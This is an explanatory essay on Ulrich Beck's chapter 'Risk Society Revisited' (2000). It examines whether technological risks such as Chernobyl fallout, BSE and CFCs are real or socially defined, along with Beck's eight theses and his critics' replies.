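# Ulrich Beck's "Risk Society Revisited" (2000): are technological risks real or socially defined?

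## The theory of the risk society and the dispute over what a risk is

Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) was a German sociologist best known for his theory of the *risk society*, a modern society whose central conflicts concern dangers that its own industry, science and technology produce. His chapter "Risk Society Revisited" (2000) restated the theory and answered its early critics. Much of the argument was about whether a technological risk exists, with a definite size, before anyone has noticed it, or whether people turn something into a risk by the way they define it. Beck held that both are true.

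### The thesis of 1986

*Risk Society* (Beck 1992, first published in German in 1986) argues that industrial societies fought over the distribution of wealth. As Western welfare states brought hunger and want under control, and as the side effects of industry grew, people also began to fight over who has to live with the dangers. Despite the book's title, Beck wrote, "We do not yet live in a risk society", though he dated the start of the shift in West Germany to the early 1970s at the latest.

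Beck argued that the new dangers come from industry's success. Medieval streets stank because towns had too little hygienic technology, whereas modern pollution comes from producing too much. He called the wider process *reflexive modernization*, in which the side effects of modern society undermine and change its own institutions.

The Chernobyl disaster shows what Beck had in mind. In April 1986 a reactor exploded in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried radioactive material across Europe. An article in Foreign Policy describes two belts of especially heavy fallout, one reaching north-west over Scandinavia and the other running south across Slovenia, Austria and Bavaria. Neither Bavarians nor their government had any say over the reactor, and people could not see, smell or taste the fallout. Parents wanted to know whether children could play in sand pits and which foods were safe. To follow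 the answers, they had to learn what a becquerel was (one radioactive decay per second) and then choose among conflicting tests and recommendations. In Beck's terms, people needed the "sensory organs" of science, meaning theories, experiments and instruments, to perceive the hazard.

Insurance and compensation fail too. An insurer can price a factory fire because fires are common, and each one happens at a known place and time to people the insurer can identify. A reactor accident has none of these properties. Beck pointed out that its victims include people born years later and far away, and he wrote that nuclear plants "are not privately insured or insurable". He concluded that the established calculation of risk collapses when institutions apply it to such dangers, and that continuing to use it makes the dangers look legitimate.

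The book came out in the spring of 1986, at about the same time as the fallout from Chernobyl. Beck seems to have drafted the opening chapter earlier, since the reactor accident he discusses there is the 1979 one at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The book greatly influenced German sociology. According to the introduction to the English edition, the German Sociological Association alluded to Beck's thesis in the title of its 1990 conference, "The Modernization of Modernization?"

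### Realism and constructivism about risk

Suppose 2,000 villagers drink from a well with too little arsenic to taste, but enough to give each of them an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of dying of cancer. *Realism* about risk is the view that the villagers run this risk whether or not anyone ever tests the water, and that a test can only discover its size, about two extra deaths.

*Constructivism* about risk is the view that perception, culture, expertise and power make something count as a risk. A constructivist can accept that there is arsenic in the village well. But two deaths from it would go unnoticed among the village's ordinary cancers until somebody chose to look for arsenic, set a limit for it, blamed a mine (or the local rock) and judged two deaths too many. Other people might take each of those steps differently, and the village would then have a different risk, or officially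 none.

The realist's usual tool is a formula from technical risk analysis:

risk = probability × size of harm

For the well, that is 0.001 × 2,000 = 2 deaths. *Retorno a la teoría de la «sociedad del riesgo»* (Beck, 2000), a Spanish version of the later chapter, gives the same formula as accident times probability. Analysts take the probability from past frequencies where they have them, and otherwise from a model. The method works well for road accidents and other frequent, bounded harms, and it lets a government compare otherwise unrelated dangers. Realism also easily explains how people can fall ill from something they have never heard of.

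The realist view has more trouble with disagreement about risk. In an invented example, a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000 people, and one person dies at a road junction every ten years. Both come to 0.1 expected deaths a year, yet hardly anyone regards them as the same risk. The engineer Chauncey Starr reported in 1969 that people accept voluntary and familiar risks more readily than involuntary ones, even where the social benefit is the same. A realist can treat these differences as public error and recommend better information, but that assumes expected deaths are the right thing to count, which multiplying probability by deaths cannot establish.

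Beck attacked the technical approach in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the opening chapter of his book. His strongest objection concerns averages. The German government's environmental advisers had reported in 1985 that the population's exposure to lead was not dangerous on average. Beck replied that if two men have two apples and one man eats both, they have eaten one each on average. Similarly, average exposure to lead can be harmless while people in a particular district or occupation are being poisoned.

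Beck also complained that accidents cannot, strictly speaking, refute a forecast of safety. This is true of a single accident, since an event with a probability of one in ten thousand years may happen next year, but a series of accidents would give a statistician good reason to reject the forecast. His remark that any probability is too large "when one accident means annihilation" follows from the formula only if the harm is infinite. The harm from Chernobyl was terrible but finite, and for finite harms the remark depends on a moral premise, such as that some losses should not be traded for benefits at any odds. Beck would probably have accepted this, because he thought that nobody can discuss risks meaningfully without taking an ethical position.

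The best-known constructivist work of the period was *Risk and Culture* (1982), by the British anthropologist Mary Douglas and the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. They argued that societies select which dangers to worry about, and that the selection protects a way of life. Douglas had already observed that people tend to blame misfortune on conduct that breaks their group's norms, which discourages that conduct. She and Wildavsky applied this to American disputes over air pollution and nuclear power. On their account, egalitarian groups fear environmental disaster because the fear justifies restraining commerce that makes people unequal. People attached to free markets or established authority play down the same dangers because admitting them would invite interference.

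This explains why people with the same data divide over nuclear power along lines that look political, which the formula does not explain. Survey evidence also supports it. Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, found that people's scores on scales of cultural outlook correlated with their perceptions of environmental and other dangers, although critics replied that such scores account for only a modest part of the variation.

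Constructivism has difficulty accounting for dangers such as arsenic in a well, which kills people even if their culture has not selected it as a risk. A theory about why groups believe in dangers also doesn't help decide which group is right. This was a problem for Douglas and Wildavsky, who were harsh about environmentalists even though, by their own reasoning, the industrialist's calm has cultural roots just as the environmentalist's alarm does. To show that the alarm was excessive, they would have needed some measure of the danger itself.

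### Both views in one chapter

Beck's opening chapter contains strong statements of each view, often a few pages apart. Some passages are fully realist. On page 19 he writes that modernization has unleashed hazards "to an extent previously unknown". On page 45 he says that urgent material need suppresses people's perception of risks, "but only the perception, not their reality or their effects", and adds that "risks denied grow especially quickly and well". On page 46 he writes that the "reality of risk threatens and grows" behind the variety of interests.

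But on page 23 he writes that risks at first exist only in terms of the knowledge about them, scientific or anti-scientific, and that people can therefore change, magnify, dramatize or minimize them "within knowledge". On page 27 he says that statements about hazards are never mere statements of fact. They also need a causal interpretation, which links the pesticide in a mother's milk to the chemical industry and to farm policy, and nobody can see such a link directly. They also need a norm, some idea of a life worth living that the pesticide violates. On page 31 he writes that the "urgency and existence of risks fluctuate" with people's values and interests.

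The word "existence" causes the trouble. If a risk's existence varies with interests, denying the risk should shrink it, but according to page 45, denial makes it grow.

The contradiction arises partly because Beck uses "risk" for two things. On page 21 he defines it as "a systematic way of dealing with hazards and insecurities" that modernization brings about, which makes risk something people do. On the next page he writes, "By risks I mean above all radioactivity". Radioactivity is a hazard, a physical process that can do damage whether or not anyone has recognised it. If the sentence on page 31 is about ways of dealing with hazards and the one on page 45 is about the hazards themselves, the contradiction mostly goes away. Beck himself asks, on page 44, for a precise distinction between the attention people pay to risks and their actual spread, but he doesn't keep to it.

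His discussion of dying forests shows how hard it is to separate the two senses. As long as people blamed bark beetles or a careless forestry office, he writes, the problem seemed to be bad forestry, not a "risk of modernization". It became a political problem, with companies and whole sectors under attack, only when people understood the damage as an effect of industry. This part of the argument is constructivist, because a new definition of the same damage creates a new risk. Yet Beck calls the beetle theory a "misdiagnosis", which implies that the damage had a real cause that people were getting wrong.

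Beck states on page 33 that risks are "both real and unreal". He means that some of the damage has already happened, while the threat of future damage moves people to act now. This contrast between present and future differs from the one between a hazard and its definition, and the later chapter covers how the two fit together.

Both risk analysts and constructivists could therefore object to Beck's theory. Risk analysts could object to his claims that "There is no expert on risk" and that risk definitions have social effects whether or not they are scientifically valid, which seemed to leave no way to tell a serious danger from a scare. Constructivists could ask how he knew that dangers were growing. His evidence was largely what scientists had measured, such as pesticide residues, nitrate in water and lead in children, yet in the same pages he denied that science had a monopoly on rationality.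 Beck later acknowledged that someone might see a naively realist misunderstanding in talk of the risk society.

Beck could not easily have given up either the claim that risks are real or the claim that they are socially defined. If hazards were not real and growing, only society's mood would have changed, and there would be no reason to call the risk society a new stage of modernity. But if the size and cause of hazards were obvious, it would be hard to explain why industry, governments and protesters fight so bitterly over what to call a risk.

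### The volume of 2000 and the versions of the chapter

Beck returned to the problem in *The risk society and beyond* (Adam, Beck and van Loon, 2000), a collection of essays on his work with an introduction and twelve chapters. Barbara Adam and Joost van Loon wrote the introduction, and Beck wrote the last chapter, which the Munich archive of his publications lists at pages 211 to 229. The other contributors include Alan Scott, who asked whether "risk society" is really "angst society"; Scott Lash on "risk culture"; Hilary Rose on trust and the new genetics; Alan Irwin, Stuart Allan and Ian Welsh on nuclear risks; and Ruth Levitas on risk and utopia. Adam and colleagues meant the book to introduce and criticise *Risk Society*, and to cover dangers from genetic and cybernetic technologies that Beck had not foreseen in 1986.

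The chapter exists in several versions. A closely related text had already appeared in October 1999 as the last chapter of Beck's collection *World Risk Society*, with "Critiques" added to the subtitle. A Spanish geographers' journal then printed a translation of part of that text, which Beck had released for the purpose. The issue is dated 2000, although the journal accepted the article only in June 2001. The translation's reference list cites the essays by Lash and others under what looks like an earlier title for the joint volume, *Repositioning Risk*, so Beck was evidently answering those essays before they were in print. Cosgrave (2006) reprinted the English chapter in *The Sociology of Risk and Gambling Reader*, published by Routledge.

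Beck opens *Risk Society Revisited* by admitting that, in an age of constructivism, it seems naive or even contradictory to distinguish an earlier industrial modernity from the world risk society of today. Within a constructivist framework, nobody can declare what really is or is not. He first responds only that this "does not square with my experience", then makes his main argument in eight theses about what a risk is.

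## How Beck's chapter makes risk both real and constructed

Beck wants to make the factual claim that society has changed, which a strict constructivist cannot do. He thinks sociologists have missed the change because they use categories such as class, family, gender roles, industry and the nation state. Early in the chapter, he describes conventional social science as "caught up in a circular argument". A researcher who sorts every household by class and every statistic by country will find classes and countries, and will then report that society is still made up of them. Max Weber, a founder of German sociology, thought that rational organisation had shut modern people in an "iron cage", but Beck thinks the cage consists of the categories of classical social science.

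The charge of circularity is too strong, because a survey that records people's class can also show that class no longer predicts how they vote. But the argument explains why Beck needs both views of risk. He treats the old categories as constructions that people made in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and can replace, and the transformation behind them as real.

Beck combines the two views in a practical way. He says that nobody should have to swear allegiance to realism or constructivism, and that deciding between them is "a matter of choosing the appropriate means for a desired goal" (quoted in Gabe Mythen's *Ulrich Beck*, 2004). Someone who wants to know how many cattle carry a disease should assume that each animal either has it or doesn't. Someone who wants to know why two countries with the same figures reacted differently should study their newspapers, farm lobbies and eating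 habits. *Contradictory approaches?*, an article on research into industrial risks, supports this use of both approaches. It argues that constructivists neglect the material production of risks, while realists neglect how people construct them through communication.

A choice of method does not settle what a risk is, however. If one sociologist assumes that risks exist before anyone notices them and another assumes the opposite, both may do useful research, but they cannot both be right about the same risk. In his eight theses, Beck tries to describe what a risk is.

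### Neither safety nor damage

Beck's main example is bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), a fatal brain disease that British vets identified in 1986. It spread through cattle feed that contained the remains of other cattle. The infectious agent is a prion, a misfolded protein that makes normal copies of itself misfold too. The government banned such feed for cattle in 1988 and the most dangerous offal from human food in 1989, while ministers kept telling the public that beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that ten people had a new variant of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (CJD), a rare and fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. NCJDRSU's *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK* (2025), the national surveillance unit's official table, lists three deaths from variant CJD in 1995. After the announcement, consumers stopped buying beef,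 and the market collapsed.

Beck begins his theses by separating risk from damage. If they were the same, he says, every insurance company would have gone bankrupt. People start talking about risk when they stop trusting that they are safe, and the talk loses its point once the disaster happens. In between, the threatened event does not exist, but it already shapes what people think and do. Beck calls this *real virtuality*. He later defined risk more briefly, in *Living and coping with world risk society*, as "the anticipation of catastrophe."

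Some people in Britain still live in this condition. The UK Health Security Agency's *Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD) surveillance update 2024* (2024) describes how health organisations monitor people told by doctors that they are "at increased risk" of CJD. They include patients who received blood from donors who later developed variant CJD. Such a patient may feel well and never fall ill, but has to tell surgeons about the risk before an operation and can no longer give blood.

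Beck concludes that a risk and its public definition are the same thing. A risk can then be "real" only in its effects. A false rumour about beef could have emptied butchers' shops as thoroughly as a true report did, so this thesis alone gives no way to tell a danger from a rumour. Beck accepts this in his later text, where he says it is irrelevant whether the world is objectively safer than others, because people who anticipate disaster feel compelled to act either way.

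Beck borrows an idea from his co-editor Joost van Loon to explain how an event that has not happened can have such effects. Van Loon describes a risk as something *becoming real*, and argues that nobody can understand it apart from the scientific, political, economic and popular forms in which people encounter it. In the case of BSE, scientists first studied prions under laboratory microscopes. Computer simulations then turned their findings into images, which television news showed to people who did not intend to check them. Viewers could now picture a normal protein turning harmful, and they learned that this might be linked to eating beef. They then had to decide whether to eat beef and whether to give it to their children, so a disease that had seemed to strike by chance became a risk they could take or refuse.

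The images probably mattered less than van Loon suggests, since the government's announcement would have alarmed people even without a picture of a prion. But the change he describes did happen. Someone who ate a hamburger in 1987 may have caught a fatal disease from it without making any decision about CJD. By April 1996, eating a hamburger involved such a decision, although the hamburger was probably much safer.

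The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann called a possible loss a *risk* when people attribute it to a decision, and a *danger* when they attribute it to something outside their control. By these definitions, the makers of cattle feed took a risk, while the people who ate the beef faced a danger. Beck finds the distinction useful, but objects that it leaves open who has the right to make such decisions for everyone else.

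### Acting on an imagined future

In his second thesis, Beck says that an imagined future, such as an anticipated disaster, replaces the past as the cause of what people do in the present. His example is the globalisation of work. By his figures, German employers had moved at most 10 per cent of jobs to countries with cheaper labour, such as India and Korea, and most of the workers affected were low-paid and low-skilled. Yet companies could use the prospect of further moves to challenge trade unions and the whole welfare state.

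Taken literally, the thesis is false, because an event that has not happened cannot cause anything. People act on what they now believe about the future, and they base that belief on past events. In 1996 consumers feared an epidemic because ten people already had the disease. Still, ten patients in a country of nearly 60 million would hardly have ruined the beef market if nobody had thought that thousands more might follow.

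### Calculation and morality

Forecasts of this kind usually come with a verdict, such as "safe" or "too dangerous". Beck argues in his third thesis that statements about risk are neither purely factual nor purely evaluative. He calls them *mathematicized morality* because they contain a calculation and depend on a cultural standard of what makes life tolerable.

Suppose, to invent a figure, that eating British beef for a year carries a one-in-a-million chance of variant CJD, and that 50 million people eat it. The expected toll is 50 deaths. A minister who calls beef safe on this basis is also judging that 50 deaths are tolerable, perhaps because a ban would ruin thousands of farmers. Another minister could accept the same figure and call beef unsafe, and the arithmetic cannot show which of them is right.

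Values also affect how much evidence people want before they make a claim. In 1990 British ministers could truthfully say that nobody had shown BSE to infect humans. To go further and say "beef is safe", they had to decide whether it would be worse to ruin farmers over a disease that was harmless to people or to let people eat something deadly.

Britain and the European Union reached opposite practical conclusions from the same evidence. In *Material risks*, the sociologist Raymond Murphy recounts that the British government concluded from the scientific evidence that the risk was extremely low. An EU veterinary committee examined that evidence and recommended a total worldwide ban on British beef exports. The two positions are compatible, since a government can think a risk extremely low and still not worth taking. But the episode doesn't prove the two sides differed over values. The committee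 may have had less faith in British slaughterhouses, which is a disagreement about facts, and other member states had their own beef markets to protect.

A realist could reply to Beck that the two parts of a risk statement are easy to separate. "The chance is one in a million" is a factual claim, true or false whatever anyone thinks about farmers, and "that is tolerable" is a value judgement. This is correct, and it limits Beck's thesis, which fits verdicts such as "safe", "acceptable" and "too risky" much better than it fits the estimates behind them. Still, the verdicts are what governments announce and people argue about. Hence Beck thinks that risk statements require both technical skill and knowledge of cultural norms, and that the question behind them is how people want to live.

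Beck gives two reasons why such disputes become bitter. Nearly everyone values survival, and even Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century defender of strong government, allowed citizens to resist a state that threatened their lives. People also come to suspect that the institutions meant to protect them are endangering them. They had good grounds for suspicion over BSE, because a single British ministry was responsible for both promoting agriculture and ensuring food safety.

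### Control, knowledge and unawareness

In his fourth thesis, on the origin of these dangers, Beck describes modernity as a project of control that the nation state pursues with technology and social policy. In its first phase, from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries to the early twentieth, experts developed statistics and insurance to make unpredictable events predictable. Later, as industry transformed nature and traditions became optional, attempts at control began to create new uncertainty, which Beck and the British sociologist Anthony Giddens call *manufactured uncertainty*. For example, turning slaughterhouse waste into cheap protein for cattle extended control over nature and cost, but it also gave Britain a disease whose effects no insurer or epidemiologist could predict.

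The BSE case also counts against any claim that attempts to control risks always enlarge them. Beck says only that many do. With BSE, better control largely corrected an earlier failure of control. Once vets had traced the disease to the feed, the 1988 ban worked. Cases kept rising until 1992, because the disease takes about five years to show in cattle, but then they fell steeply.

In his fifth thesis, Beck says that growing knowledge can create risks too. A genetic test can show people who feel healthy that they carry a disease, and so give them choices their grandparents never faced. But risks also come from *unawareness*, or not knowing. Beck is more interested in cases where even the best experts cannot know than in the usual idea of ignorance as a gap that someone will eventually fill. Calculating probabilities never rules out a single event, and specialists can dispute one another's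 detailed results because they start from different assumptions.

In 1996 the crucial unknown was the incubation period of variant CJD, the time between infection and the first symptoms. A short period would have meant that most of the victims had already fallen ill, and a period of several decades that nearly all of them were still to come. More research could not have settled the matter that spring, although much of it became clear later. So BSE is a better example of what experts cannot know in time than of what they cannot know at all, though the delay is still a serious problem for anyone who has to choose a policy.

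Beck thinks two responses to uncertain risks go wrong. The first is to wait for certainty, which lets the danger grow. The British prime minister, John Major, complained of consumers' "hysteria" over beef, and Beck takes this to imply that only certain knowledge should force anyone to act. The second is to treat a lack of knowledge as itself a reason to act, which makes everything risky and leaves fear without limit. Beck adds that people learn from awareness of risk what to avoid, but not what to do instead. He notes that Major also encouraged people to play the National Lottery, and compares everyday life at the time to a lottery of misfortunes in which the winner falls ill and which people could hardly avoid entering.

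They also could not avoid it by living somewhere else. In his sixth thesis, Beck calls the new risks "glocal", meaning both global and local, a word he takes from the sociologist Roland Robertson. Air, water and the food chain carry dangers across borders, and news of them travels even faster. Britain had exported beef and contaminated feed for years. After March 1996, butchers in countries with few or no known cases of BSE also lost customers, so the economic damage spread much further than the human disease.

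### Impact and knowledge

The theses so far mostly concern what people believe, decide and fear. Beck returns to realism in his seventh thesis, using a distinction from Barbara Adam, another of his co-editors. *Impact* is what a hazard does, which stems from industrial production and scientific practice. *Knowledge* is what people know and say about the hazard, which depends on a culture's history and symbols and on the institutions that produce knowledge. For Beck, risks are real because of their impacts, and people construct them through knowledge.

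The effects of a risk can occur far from the people who learn about them. Radiation and synthetic chemicals spread around the world, but people always perceive them from a particular place and learn about distant effects only through television, computers and imagination. The sociologist Michael Carolan makes a similar point about dioxin and radon, which people have to detect with machines and statistical models.

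The gap in time matters even more for BSE. Beck notes that some of the Britons who died of variant CJD had been vegetarians in their last years. If they caught the disease by eating meat, they were infected before they gave it up, so the impact had gone unseen at least since then. The history of BSE therefore looks quite different depending on whether one follows the impact or people's knowledge of it.

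| Period | Impact | Knowledge and response |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1986 | Infected feed reaches cattle, and infected beef reaches people | None |
| 1986–1995 | Cattle cases climb to a peak in 1992; infected people mostly have no symptoms | Vets identify BSE; the government restricts feed and offal; ministers call beef safe |
| 1996 | Most human exposure is probably over; ten people die of variant CJD | The government announces the link; the beef market collapses; the EU bans British beef exports |
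| 2000 | Deaths from variant CJD peak at 28 | Scientists still disagree about how many people will die |

People worried least about the beef when it was most dangerous. If we treated the risk as purely constructed, we would date it from 1986 or even 1996 and miss the years when many of the victims caught the disease. A purely realist history would record the infections, but it could not explain why the market collapsed when it did, since the meat had not suddenly become more dangerous.

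The distinction also helps with a puzzle in Beck's earlier book, where risks seemed to depend on people's interests but also to grow when people denied them. If officials deny a hazard, public knowledge of it stays low, nobody demands action, and the impact grows. Beck cites the environmental devastation of Eastern Europe under communism as an example. Similarly, if the British government had refused to acknowledge the cattle disease in 1988, it would have had no reason to change the feed, and more meat from infected animals would have reached the shops.

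The distinction is harder to reconcile with Beck's first thesis, which equates a risk with its public definition. Rasborg (2012), in *'(World) risk society' or 'new rationalities of risk'?*, criticises the theory for this kind of ambiguity.

Beck ends with his eighth thesis, that nature and culture can no longer be clearly separated. He agrees with the French sociologist Bruno Latour that people live in a world of hybrids, but objects that "hybrid" only describes what something is not. He proposes "risk" as the positive term, for a human product that combines technology, mathematics, politics, ethics, mass media and cultural perception. BSE fits this description well because it involves proteins and animals, but also an industry that fed ground-up cattle to other cattle.

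Beck says that nobody can separate these elements and still understand the cultural and political dynamics of a risk. The limit to cultural and political dynamics matters, because the vets who stopped the epidemic did separate the elements. They isolated one cause, the feed, and left the politics of British farming to others. On the pragmatic view, whether to separate the elements depends on whether one wants to stop the epidemic or explain the panic.

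### The forecasts and the deaths

In the 1990s, forecasts of deaths from variant CJD ranged from about a hundred to a million. According to NCJDRSU, 178 people had died of it in the United Kingdom by 10 February 2025, and no known patient was still alive. The diagnosis was confirmed in 123 of these cases and probable in the other 55. Deaths peaked at 28 in 2000 and then fell quickly, with the most recent in 2016.

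The forecasts varied so much mainly because nobody knew the incubation period. By the end of 1996, 13 people had died. That number was consistent with a final toll of 26, if half of the eventual deaths had already happened, or 130,000, if only one in ten thousand had because most infections would take decades to produce symptoms. Epidemiologists also had to guess how much infected tissue people had eaten, how much it took to infect someone, and how many people were genetically susceptible.

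As the years passed without a surge of deaths, the high forecasts became untenable. Most of the people who were going to die had probably caught the disease before 1996, and their number was the same whether a newspaper forecast a hundred deaths or a million. The realist is right in this case that the size of the hazard did not depend on anyone's estimate.

Yet nobody knew that size in 1996. Ministers, farmers and parents had only the forecasts, and a forecast that reached into the hundreds of thousands was a good reason for precautions, even though the outcome proved to be near the bottom of the range. The low toll doesn't show that the precautions were needless, because the restrictions on feed and offal must have prevented some infections, and no one can count the people who would otherwise have died. The death count is also an imperfect measure of the hazard, since someone can carry the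 infection for decades and die of something else.

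## Objections to holding both views, and Beck's replies

### Risk culture and hybrids

The sociologist Scott Lash, who co-wrote a 1994 book with Beck and Giddens, wanted to replace "risk society" with "risk culture". Robert Porter, reviewing the volume by Adam and colleagues, explains that for Lash the word "society" implies a fixed order of institutions, rules and ranks. Lash's risk cultures are looser groupings, often hostile to institutions, whose members respond to danger with feeling and imagination as well as calculation.

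Lash relies on Immanuel Kant's distinction between determinate and reflective judgement. An actuary who prices a driver's insurance from accident tables makes a determinate judgement, because he applies an existing rule to a case. When genetically modified food was new, people deciding whether to eat it had no such rule, so they needed reflective judgement. Beck ties the distinction to historical periods by equating determinate judgement with the calculation of risks in the first phase of modernity, which leaves reflective judgement for the manufactured uncertainties of the second.

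Beck therefore sees little difference between a risk culture and a risk society. But he keeps the word "society" because of what he calls *relations of definition*, the rules, institutions and powers that determine what counts as a risk, what counts as proof and who is responsible. This is a good reason, because although dread of modified soya may bring campaigners together, a regulator decides whether shops can sell it and a court decides whether an injured customer can sue.

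But Beck makes a concession to reach this agreement. At the end of his reply to Lash, he equates a risk with its public definition, which is about as much as Lash could have asked for.

Bruno Latour objected to the choice between nature and society. In *We Have Never Been Modern*, he argued that modern people claim to keep the two apart while constantly producing mixtures of them. The hole in the ozone layer, for instance, involves atmospheric chemistry, refrigerator companies and diplomats. If Latour is right, realists and constructivists both wrongly assume that the natural and social parts of a risk can be separated.

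Beck agrees with Latour but prefers to speak of risks rather than hybrids. However, many hybrids are not risks. A guide dog is the product of biology, breeding, training and charity, and hardly anyone would call it a risk. Beck also uses "risk" both for things such as the ozone hole and for society's way of observing them. He says that risks are man-made hybrids, and also that risk is the form in which a hybrid society observes and criticises its own hybridity.

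Beck and Latour also agreed less than Beck suggests. Beck's theory depends on a break between an earlier modernity and a later one. If people have never been modern, as Latour argues in *We Have Never Been Modern*, there was no such break.

### Decline, fear and class

Beck raises another objection himself. A critic might read the risk society as a naively realist story of mounting dangers, and so as a new version of Oswald Spengler's *The Decline of the West* (1918–22), which treated civilisations as organisms that grow old and die.

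Beck answers that people can also understand risk reflexively. When a society sees itself as a risk society, its foundations and aims become matters of public dispute, and its institutions begin to change. Beck thinks that modern society is becoming less like the technocratic prison, similar to Weber's iron cage, that Michel Foucault and the Frankfurt School of critical theorists had depicted. He points out that technicians may insist a chemical plant is safe while insurers refuse to cover it, so modern institutions end up criticising one another. Klaus Rasborg argues in *Ulrich Beck* (2021) that Beck was not a prophet of doom, because he stressed what people could do about global risks.

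Beck's own comparisons are less hopeful. He likens a society that calls itself a risk society to a Catholic confessing his sins. Few sinners want to change, he says, and confessing lets the rest enjoy the bad life and its threats at the same time. He also warns of a "risk trap", in which people who see danger everywhere become too alarmed to do anything.

Even if modern institutions are becoming more open to change, that answers only the charge that Beck preaches decline. Institutions can change in response to a danger that does not exist, so the change would not show that he was right about the hazards.

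Alan Scott targets this weakness when he asks whether the risk society is really an "angst society". Beck had practically invited the question by summing up class society in the words "I am hungry" and risk society in the words "I am afraid", as Jong (2022) recounts in *World Risk Society and Constructing Cosmopolitan Realities*.

In the Spanish version of his theses, Beck names neither Scott nor Ruth Levitas. He came closer to answering Scott in a lecture at the London School of Economics, *Living in the world risk society* (Beck, 2006). He recalled that a couple of months before the BSE crisis broke out, a colleague at a British conference had detected a "German taste" of security and wealth in his theory and said that Britain could not afford to be a risk society.

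The story counts against the idea that only comfortable Germans worry about such things. But Beck mainly answers critics who talk of hysteria by arguing that anticipating a catastrophe makes people act, however safe they are. This concedes most of Scott's point, since a society that was unusually frightened but not unusually endangered would then count as a risk society.

According to Porter, Levitas objected on political grounds that Beck and Giddens "utopianize the present" by glossing over the continuing influence of class and capitalism. She also found their proposals not utopian enough, because the two men seemed to accept that "capitalism is the only game in town".

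Beck ends his theses with a utopia, a "responsible modernity" that different cultures would invent for themselves, but he doesn't say who would own the factories. In the 2006 lecture he says more directly that exposure to risk is replacing class as the main inequality of modern society. He adds that powerful people and governments can define risks to minimise their own and maximise other people's.

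This answer is weak if the people with that power are mostly those with money. Beck wrote in 1986 that poverty is hierarchical and smog is democratic. Scott replied that smog is hierarchical too, as long as some places have less of it than others. Gabe Mythen's article *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'* also disputes how much the risk society perspective explains. The historian Lawrence Culver makes a point similar to Scott's about climate change in *Revisiting Risk Society* (Culver, Egner and colleagues, 2011), a set of essays that grew out of a meeting with Beck in Munich. Bavaria was already planning for changes in its rainfall and rivers, while Bangladesh had far less money to adapt.

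Levitas's objection also applies to Beck's attempt to be both a realist and a constructivist. Beck treats class as an old category that sociologists impose on their data. But just as radiation harms people who have never heard of it, poverty can shorten the lives of people whom no statistician has sorted by class. Beck needs a reason to be a realist about radiation but not about poverty. Evidence that class no longer predicts people's health or exposure to pollution would justify the distinction, but the age of the category does not.

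### Can a risk grow if nobody has defined it?

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers used as coolants in refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Beck notes that they proposed this about forty-five years after the coolant's discovery, and that nobody could have suspected the harm at the start.

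Two of Beck's theses imply opposite answers to whether there was a risk to the ozone layer in 1960. His first thesis equates a risk with its public definition, which implies there was no risk, because nobody had defined it yet. His seventh thesis says that the impacts of a risk grow precisely because nobody knows, or wants to know, about them. This implies the risk already existed, since CFCs were escaping into the air every year. Beck cannot hold both positions if "risk" means the same thing in both theses.

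A defender could point out that in the seventh thesis Beck says that *impacts* grow, not risks. But a little later he suggests, as a possible "law" of the risk society, that the fewer risks the public recognises, the more risks society produces, which means he also calls the unrecognised things risks.

A more promising reply would be that somebody usually knows about the risk. Beck's example is asbestos, which industry used more and more during the Second World War because it was durable and cheap. Manufacturers preferred to ignore medical warnings. In such cases, experts have already defined the risk, but the public has not yet accepted their definition. This reply works for risks that people deny, but not for CFCs in 1960, which no expert had connected with the ozone layer.

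The contradiction disappears if Beck uses "hazard" for physical processes such as the build-up of CFCs in the atmosphere, which can go unnoticed, and "risk" for how people interpret them. Under these definitions, the ozone layer faced a hazard in 1960 but there was not yet a risk, while a false rumour about poisoned food creates a risk without a hazard. Beck already makes most of this distinction when he separates impact from knowledge, and the first thesis only has to give up any claim about hazards.

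Separating real hazards from their socially constructed definitions makes Beck's position consistent but less original. He had claimed that risks themselves are both real and constructed, whereas many sociologists already believed that hazards are real and their definitions are constructed. In her textbook *Risk* (1999), Deborah Lupton calls this view "weak" constructionism and attributes it to Beck. He can still claim to have described how hazards and definitions affect each other. A hazard can force people to revise their definitions, and a new definition can lead a government to ban a gas.

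Beck would also depend more on scientists than he liked to admit. Nobody can see or smell the loss of ozone, and only people who understood atmospheric chemistry could have warned of it in 1974. Beck could accept their findings and still deny that they should decide how much damage is tolerable. But his remark that there is no expert on risk would then mean only that nobody is an expert on what other people should put up with.

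Beck's "law" is also difficult to test. We know about CFCs and asbestos because scientists eventually detected the damage. We have no list of hazards that nobody noticed and faded when a factory closed or a product went out of fashion. The hazards we discover are likely to be the ones that grew, so we can't use them to show that neglect usually makes hazards grow. A safer claim is that people who don't know about a hazard lack one reason to reduce it.

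Beck might reply with his pragmatic advice to use whichever view suits the question, but this sets the contradiction aside without resolving it. In the seventh thesis, he explains that a hazard grows because people fail to recognise it. This explanation needs separate terms for the hazard and for people's recognition of it, so nobody can give it by switching between realism and constructivism.

### Later attempts to settle the question

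Rasborg (2012) finds the same ambiguity elsewhere in Beck's theory, both in the relation between knowledge and unawareness and in the role of the mass media. For example, Beck does not make clear whether journalists reveal dangers or help to create them.

Rasborg draws on Jeffrey Alexander, Niklas Luhmann and Mitchell Dean for alternatives to the idea that the risk society is a new social reality driven mainly by technology. He suggests it might be better described as a change in how late modern society understands itself, a new vocabulary of crisis, or new ways of governing people through calculations of risk.

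Because these alternatives move towards constructivism, they are clearer than Beck's theory, and a historian could test them against newspapers and government files. A theory of changing vocabularies can explain why politicians began to talk about the ozone layer, but explaining why the layer was thinning also requires chemistry.

In *Contradictory approaches?*, Andreas Metzner-Szigeth argues that a risk construction's validity depends partly on its cultural weight and partly on how well it helps a society manage reality. He judges the latter by whether the construction brings people's expectations into line with events, which allows societies to improve their constructions through experience.

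Suppose an agency lists a hundred chemicals and gives each a 70 per cent chance of harming fish. If later studies find that about seventy do, people have reason to trust the agency's methods. If only five do, the agency has been raising false alarms, however many people believed it. Comparing predictions with outcomes gives Beck a way to prefer a true report to an equally influential rumour, which his first thesis does not provide.

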